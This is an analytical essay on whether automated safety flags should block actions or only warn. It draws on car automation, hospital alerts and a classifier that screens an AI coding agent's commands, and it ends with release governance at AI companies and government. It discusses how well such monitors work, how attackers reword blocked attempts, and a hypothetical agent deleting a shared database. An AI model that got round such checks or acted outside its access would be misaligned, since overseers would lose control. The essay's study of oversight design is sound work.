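Automatic braking can prevent more crashes than a warning that uses the same detector. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. A warning prevents a crash only if the system detects the danger, the system notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. Suppose the chances of the three steps are 95%, 99% and 70%. The warning would then prevent 66% of crashes, and automatic braking would prevent 94%.

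The same false detection can trigger a warning or automatic braking, but braking is more dangerous because a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind. However, automatic braking can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. A warning can't wait as long because the driver needs time to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. Here the machine has to prevent an action rather than supply a missing one. With hard protection, the car briefly ignores the steering. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when it is wrong, it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

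A silent block can be less of a nuisance than a warning. If a car's safety system wrongly predicts a lane change, a warning sounds for no reason. If the system stiffens the wheel instead, a driver who stays in the lane may never notice. Limits on an AI agent's access have the same advantage. If an agent has no access to other teams' databases, its developer sees nothing unless the agent tries to use one.

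Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked lane changes, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did.

The simulated systems never made mistakes, so drivers might like real ones less. But a developer may mind a blocked command less than a driver minds a blocked lane change, because the agent chose the command. This is a guess, and it is less likely to hold if the developer is in a hurry.

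### Setting the alarm with the operator in mind

So far the detector's sensitivity has been fixed, but designers can change it. In the 1980s they usually chose the setting that gave the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this setting is generally wrong if a person then checks the alarms. They modelled the alarm and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. The whole system's performance depended heavily on how the alarm's setting interacted with the person's way of monitoring. They concluded that designers could improve performance greatly by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

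The error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier illustrate the problem. The first stage alone is sensitive, and the two stages together are more selective. The table is based on a hypothetical million actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | About 85,000 | About 4,100 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions stopped by an attentive operator (90% of those flagged) | 84 | 75 |
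| Dangerous actions stopped by an inattentive operator (13.6% of those flagged) | 13 | 11 |

The sensitive setting would catch more dangerous actions if the operator's attention never changed, but it produces about 20 times as many flags. If the operator could stay attentive through 4,100 flags but not through 85,000, the selective setting would catch 75 dangerous actions and the sensitive one 13. Nobody has measured how much this operator's attention declines, but a smaller decline would also put the selective setting ahead. In the flight-simulator experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, which gives some reason to expect a decline here.

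A blocking flag doesn't depend on the operator's attention, but the sensitive setting would still produce many false blocks. Compared with the selective setting, it would stop ten more dangerous actions and about 81,000 more harmless ones. The extra blocks would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 7,800 times as harmful as a false block. A company might therefore be right to block at the selective setting but not at the sensitive one, so it needs to choose the setting and the flag's authority together.

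### Where the rule can mislead

The base rate is often little more than a guess, and the threshold depends heavily on it. For the typical operator, the threshold falls from 55 to about 5 if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and rises to about 540 if 1 in 100,000 is. A company can instead estimate *p* directly by having experts check a sample of flags. If they check 200 and find that four are right, the best estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which puts the threshold between about 20 and 200. That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough to decide whether to block a deletion that would cost 12,000 times as much as a false block.

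A sample from one kind of work may be a poor guide to another. On the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, auto mode blocked harmless actions about as often as out-of-scope ones. Such a flag adds no information, so *p* is no higher than the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a miss would have to do more than 11,000 times as much harm as a false block for blocking to be justified.

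People may also disagree about how much worse the harm would be than a false block, but they only need to agree on which side of the threshold the ratio lies. If one manager thinks losing the database would be 200 times as bad as a false block and another says 20,000 times, both should support blocking for the typical developer. If their estimates are 20 and 500, they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the managers can't use the rule to settle the argument. Inagaki and Sheridan similarly argue that no single alarm threshold will satisfy all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they see risk. If the harm would affect only one person, that person could choose the setting.

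This won't work if other people bear the harm, as they do when a developer approves the deletion of a shared database. False blocks can also harm others. An AI company that bans an innocent user may lose one subscription, while the user loses a tool they need for work. *M* and *B* should include everyone's losses, not just the rule-setter's.

Adding up everyone's losses can hide unfairness. A thousand false blocks spread over a thousand people are a minor irritation, but if they all fall on the same ten biology students, those students may be unable to do their work. The average number of false blocks per user is the same in both cases.

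The operator may make some of the same errors as the machine, so the company should measure *h* and *f* on flagged actions rather than on all actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, compared with 13.6% overall, so this change to *h* moves the threshold only from 55 to 56. It could matter much more for *f*, because a harmless command that looks dangerous to a classifier may also look dangerous to a careful reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly stopped half of the harmless commands that the classifier flagged, the reviewer's threshold would fall from 441 to 245, because the reviewer would approve fewer of those commands.

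An attacker who is blocked knows immediately that the attempt failed and can reword it and try again, but learns nothing from a flag that only a reviewer sees. Attackers can also trigger blocks on purpose, for example by entering wrong passwords until the real owner can't log in. Because attackers can change their methods and make earlier measurements of a detector useless, the company needs to keep retesting it against both new attacks and those it used to catch. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the new version missed about 2% of the unseen attacks that the old one had caught.

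Apart from any objections to its numbers, the blocking rule can conflict with the FAA design standard, which says that automation must not remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible and automation can fail. Operators might resolve this conflict by approving automatic action in advance, as Inagaki suggests for life-saving interventions in emergencies. A pilot who has agreed to a system that takes over before a crash has given up less control than one who finds out about it in the air. But the people affected by a misuse flag often haven't agreed to automatic action in advance.

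Expected value also treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a certain but smaller loss. A company might reasonably refuse a one-in-a-million risk of a million deaths even if the calculation values it the same as one death. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria, and a company could, for instance, choose the design whose worst outcome is least bad. This favours blocking when the worst outcome is an epidemic, but it may favour restraint when the worst outcome is that police jail an innocent person, which many people would not accept in exchange for any number of prevented crimes.

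Anthropic's newer rules for auto mode include some fixed limits. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A fixed limit will sometimes stop a harmless transfer, but the classifier doesn't have to judge how convincing each request is.

### Questions to ask before a flag can block

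Companies will rarely know all six quantities in the rule, but they can usually find out enough to rule out a bad design.

| Question | A block is easier to justify if | Advice is easier to justify if |
|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the action? | It causes permanent harm | They can restore everything from a backup |
| How much time does the operator have? | Seconds, or nobody is on duty | The action can safely wait for a proper check |
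| How do operators perform in tests? | They approve dangerous and harmless actions about equally often | They stop most dangerous actions and few harmless ones |
| What does a false block cost, and who pays? | The agent retries, or someone waits a few minutes | A person loses treatment, income or liberty |
| How good is the evidence? | Independent sources agree, and recent tests cover similar cases | It comes from one sensor, or from a guess about someone's intentions |

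The answers can conflict. Warfarin orders can cause permanent harm, which favours a block, but the Philadelphia trial's hard stop also delayed urgent treatment. A reversible action may still need a block if nobody would notice the damage in time to reverse it. A strong case for blocking on one question doesn't always make up for a weak case on another. The software on the 737 MAX had little time to act, but that did not justify letting it act repeatedly on readings from one faulty sensor.

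How well operators perform is probably the easiest question to get wrong, because managers tend to imagine a careful reviewer. A company can measure performance by planting harmless test commands that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and by counting how many ordinary commands the same operators refuse. It should run the test at both the start and end of a busy day, in case attention fades as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers.

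A company can also test a block before giving it the power to stop work. For a month, the software could record which deletions it would have blocked, while the existing approval process stays in place. People who know the databases could then check a sample of those deletions and estimate how long each false block would have lasted. If most of the delays would come from absent owners, the company should appoint deputies before it turns the block on.

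## Who should be able to override a block, and who answers for it?

A deputy who can release blocked commands makes false blocks less disruptive but may also release a dangerous command by mistake. The protection a block gives therefore depends on who can lift it and what they have to do first. If the developer in the deletion case could release the command with one click, the block would work like an ordinary permission prompt.

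| Who can lift the block | In the deletion case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with a written reason | The developer types why the deletion is safe | The reason becomes a formality |
| A second person | A teammate must also approve | The teammate trusts the developer and doesn't check |
| A specialist | The database's owner decides | The owner is away |
| The operator in an emergency, with a later review | The developer deletes now and explains tomorrow | Staff treat routine work as an emergency |
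| Nobody | The agent can never delete shared databases | A harmless deletion has to happen some other way |

### Do written reasons help?

Hospital records suggest that asking staff why they overrode an alert often produces little information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records that a doctor agreed but not why. They typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

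A nonsense entry gives a reviewer nothing to check, though it doesn't show that the override was wrong. Genuine comments can reveal a problem with the alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers typed an explanation for only 18 of 496 overrides, and in six of those they said another provider had recommended the drug. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors also deferred to colleagues in their comments on an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients. If many people say a decision belongs to someone else, the hospital is probably sending the alert to the wrong person.

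Requiring a reason seems to work better when colleagues will see it. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an alert for American clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics don't help. The alert summarised the guideline and asked clinicians to give a reason in their own words, which went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If they left the box empty, the record would say that they gave no justification. If they cancelled the prescription, they didn't have to give a reason and no such note was added.

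The small pilot trial found no significant effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out a large one. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that in the larger trial that followed, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more with the alert than without it. The trial can't show whether the guideline, having to type a reason, or the prospect of colleagues reading that reason caused the larger drop.

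Clinicians could also have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis. An organisation can look for such evasion by comparing stated reasons with other records. *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, for example, compared the reasons prescribers selected for antibiotics with their notes from the visit. In the deletion case, the company could send the developer's reason to the database's owner, who would know whether it was true.

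### Does a second person catch the mistake?

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is one fewer error for about every 1,160 drugs, and the study's researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. A later systematic review, cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the second nurse checked independently.

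The second nurse probably often doesn't check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and notes that a signed record doesn't prove an independent check. In the simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the step they performed most often.

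A second approver catches far more if they judge independently of the first. Suppose each of two people would approve 10% of dangerous commands. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of dangerous commands get past both. If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. It may even do harm, because each person can assume that the other is being careful. A company can encourage independent judgement by hiding the first person's decision until the second has decided.

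### Specialists, emergencies and blocks that nobody can lift

A specialist who knows something the operator doesn't is more useful than an arbitrary second person. The owner of a database can find out who uses it, whereas a developer's teammate may know no more than the developer. But a policy of consulting a specialist isn't enough if the software doesn't enforce it. In the digoxin case, the software accepted the pharmacist's override without the required call to the doctor. If a company wants a specialist to decide, the software should wait for the specialist's answer.

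An emergency procedure lets the operator proceed immediately and explain later. Four patients in the Philadelphia trial waited for drugs they needed urgently, which is a good reason to have such a procedure for drug orders. The later review is a safeguard only if emergencies are rare. A manager can read ten explanations a month carefully but will probably skim a thousand, and staff will soon notice. The procedure is also a poor choice for irreversible actions, because a review can't restore a deleted database.

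A block that nobody can lift prevents careless overrides, but there must be another way to correct mistakes. For example, when a browser blocks a website over a faulty certificate and users can't bypass the block, the website's owner can install a new certificate.

Little research compares these five arrangements directly. For most shared data, the owner should decide, with a deputy available when the owner is away. A written reason is probably enough when the operator is risking only their own work.

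### Keeping a block accurate

A company should record each block, who lifted it, why, and what happened afterwards. It should also have experts review a random sample of all blocks, including those nobody challenged. If only one in ten wrongly blocked people complains, counting successful complaints will make false blocks look ten times rarer than they are.

Audits can find simple design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that went off when doctors began reviewing a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished, and another that appeared to outpatient staff by accident. As hard stops, either alert would have blocked people over a workflow fault.

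Planted test cases measure how many dangers get through, which ordinary records can't show. Many countries require airports to plant weapon images in X-ray screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). But some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, they may score well and still miss a real bomb.

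An AI company could plant dangerous commands to test its classifier, and send some of them to the people allowed to lift blocks. It would need many tests, because a classifier that stops all 50 planted commands could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6%. Stopping 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%, but only for dangers similar to the planted ones.

The company should also decide in advance when a flag will lose its authority to block. Suppose a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block, and developers perform like Anthropic's testers. By the earlier rule, blocking is better than asking only if at least 0.56% of flags are correct. The company couldn't reliably tell from a sample of 200 flags whether accuracy had fallen from 2% to that level, because the sample would contain about four correct flags before the fall and one after it. A sample of 1,000 would contain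 about 20 before and six after, a difference much less likely to arise by chance. Claude Code's auto mode has a cruder safeguard of this kind, which returns to asking the user after repeated blocks.

People who lose access to an account need a way to appeal, and the reviewer must have time to consider what they say. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made this point about Gmail bans in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025). He notes that reviewers have many cases and tight schedules, and may not be good at deciding who deserves a ban. An appeal is more likely to correct a mistake if a different reviewer handles it and the user can add information the software didn't have.

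### Who takes the blame?

Green (2021) objects more generally to relying on human reviewers. After surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, Green argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. Governments can use the presence of a reviewer to justify a faulty algorithm, while agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

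A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water's level, and the tank reading they used to estimate it was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

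Elish describes a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car. Yet attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver deserves some blame for looking away from the road, but Uber had assigned the driver to watch a machine that rarely needs help, a job that people are known to do badly.

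Rules can push blame towards the operator. American regulations give the pilot direct responsibility for an aircraft and final authority over it, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't work out what is happening in that time, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

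Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish suggests that this was partly because months of investigation came before the publicity, and because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Congressional investigators also held Boeing and its regulator responsible for the failures behind the 737 MAX crashes. Elish's cases show how blame can shift unfairly, but they are too few to show how often it does.

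There are good reasons to keep a human in charge despite these problems. A court can question and punish a person but not a piece of software, and Elish accepts that this makes it reasonable to hold people responsible. A person may also know context that the software lacks, such as why a patient needs two drugs that are usually dangerous together. Finally, people affected by a decision should be able to contest it before someone who can understand their argument and change the result.

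However, none of these reasons requires giving the final decision to the person nearest the machine, since a database's owner can supply context and an appeals reviewer can hear an objection. Green's proposal also has limits, because institutions, like tired reviewers, can approve bad systems. For example, the regulator had certified the 737 MAX before it crashed.

It is fairest to hold people responsible for what they had the information, time and power to change. The developer who approved the forty-first warning without reading it deserves some blame. But the company should answer for its choices to show forty harmless warnings first, leave out the list of people using the database, and let one developer delete other teams' data. If the owner had released the command after seeing that list, the owner would bear most of the responsibility.

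### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
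- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. An amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

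Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Requiring separate confirmation addresses the main weakness of the nurses' double-checks, though it may be difficult to enforce. If lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can lead to someone being detained.

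The duty to make people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness is hard to enforce, and that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A regulator could make the duty more useful by asking for test results that show how often overseers catch wrong output. The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" seems to allow this.

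Article 14 gives the power to override a block to the people the organisation assigns to oversee the system, not to every operator. These people can be specialists or supervisors. A hospital could therefore stop a junior doctor from proceeding against a high-risk AI system's warning, as long as someone with the authority to lift the block was available.

### Can safety staff stop a release?

The same question arises inside AI companies when safety staff conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release. At OpenAI, their conclusion is an advisory flag. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without its participation, so the group can't "filibuster" a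 decision.

OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decision. The company announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee. The board can use its power to block a decision only if it learns about a disagreement in time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, seems stricter but still lets leadership decide what risk is acceptable. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough, but it refers readers to the earlier framework for who decides what is acceptable.

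Advisory flags can still influence a company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This shows that the company will sometimes delay a release, but not that its safety staff could have forced the delay.

Anthropic gives more formal power to an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, this officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. Anthropic must then share the decision with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead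 relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument tempting.

Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's risk reports in public but can't stop a release. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewer.

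Companies can rewrite their own rules. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They think being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

An advisory system also depends on staff being willing to raise concerns. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment work, they wrote to its oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are parties to the dispute and acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. The structure of OpenAI's safety work is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times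 reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

A good compromise between giving safety staff a veto and leaving the decision to the chief executive would let safety staff stop a release temporarily and allow only the board to overrule them, with written reasons. Safety staff with a veto could block too often, because colleagues may blame them for a disaster but seldom for a delay, and the chief executive has to answer for the whole company. But a chief executive has an incentive to block too rarely when a release would bring in money or keep up with a rival. Under the compromise, a false block would delay a release by days or weeks, while a dangerous release may be impossible to reverse if outsiders can copy the model.

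Police referrals need a different arrangement because a mistaken referral can harm an innocent person. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the parties have disagreed about whether managers overruled OpenAI's investigators. A company could avoid that uncertainty by naming the person who decides and recording each recommendation. Someone outside the public relations and commercial teams could then review every refusal to refer a user whom investigators considered dangerous.

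### Can governments stop a release?

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up model evaluations.

The proposals differ in how much authority they would give the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so developers could not easily blame whoever was supervising the model.

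The difference between requiring approval and allowing the regulator to block a release matters most when the regulator is slow. If a company needs approval, it can't release a model until the regulator answers, and an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model for months. If the regulator only has the power to block, the company can release the model while officials are reading the evidence. Congress could reduce both problems by giving the regulator enough staff and a firm deadline, with a short extension if the evaluators find signs of serious danger.
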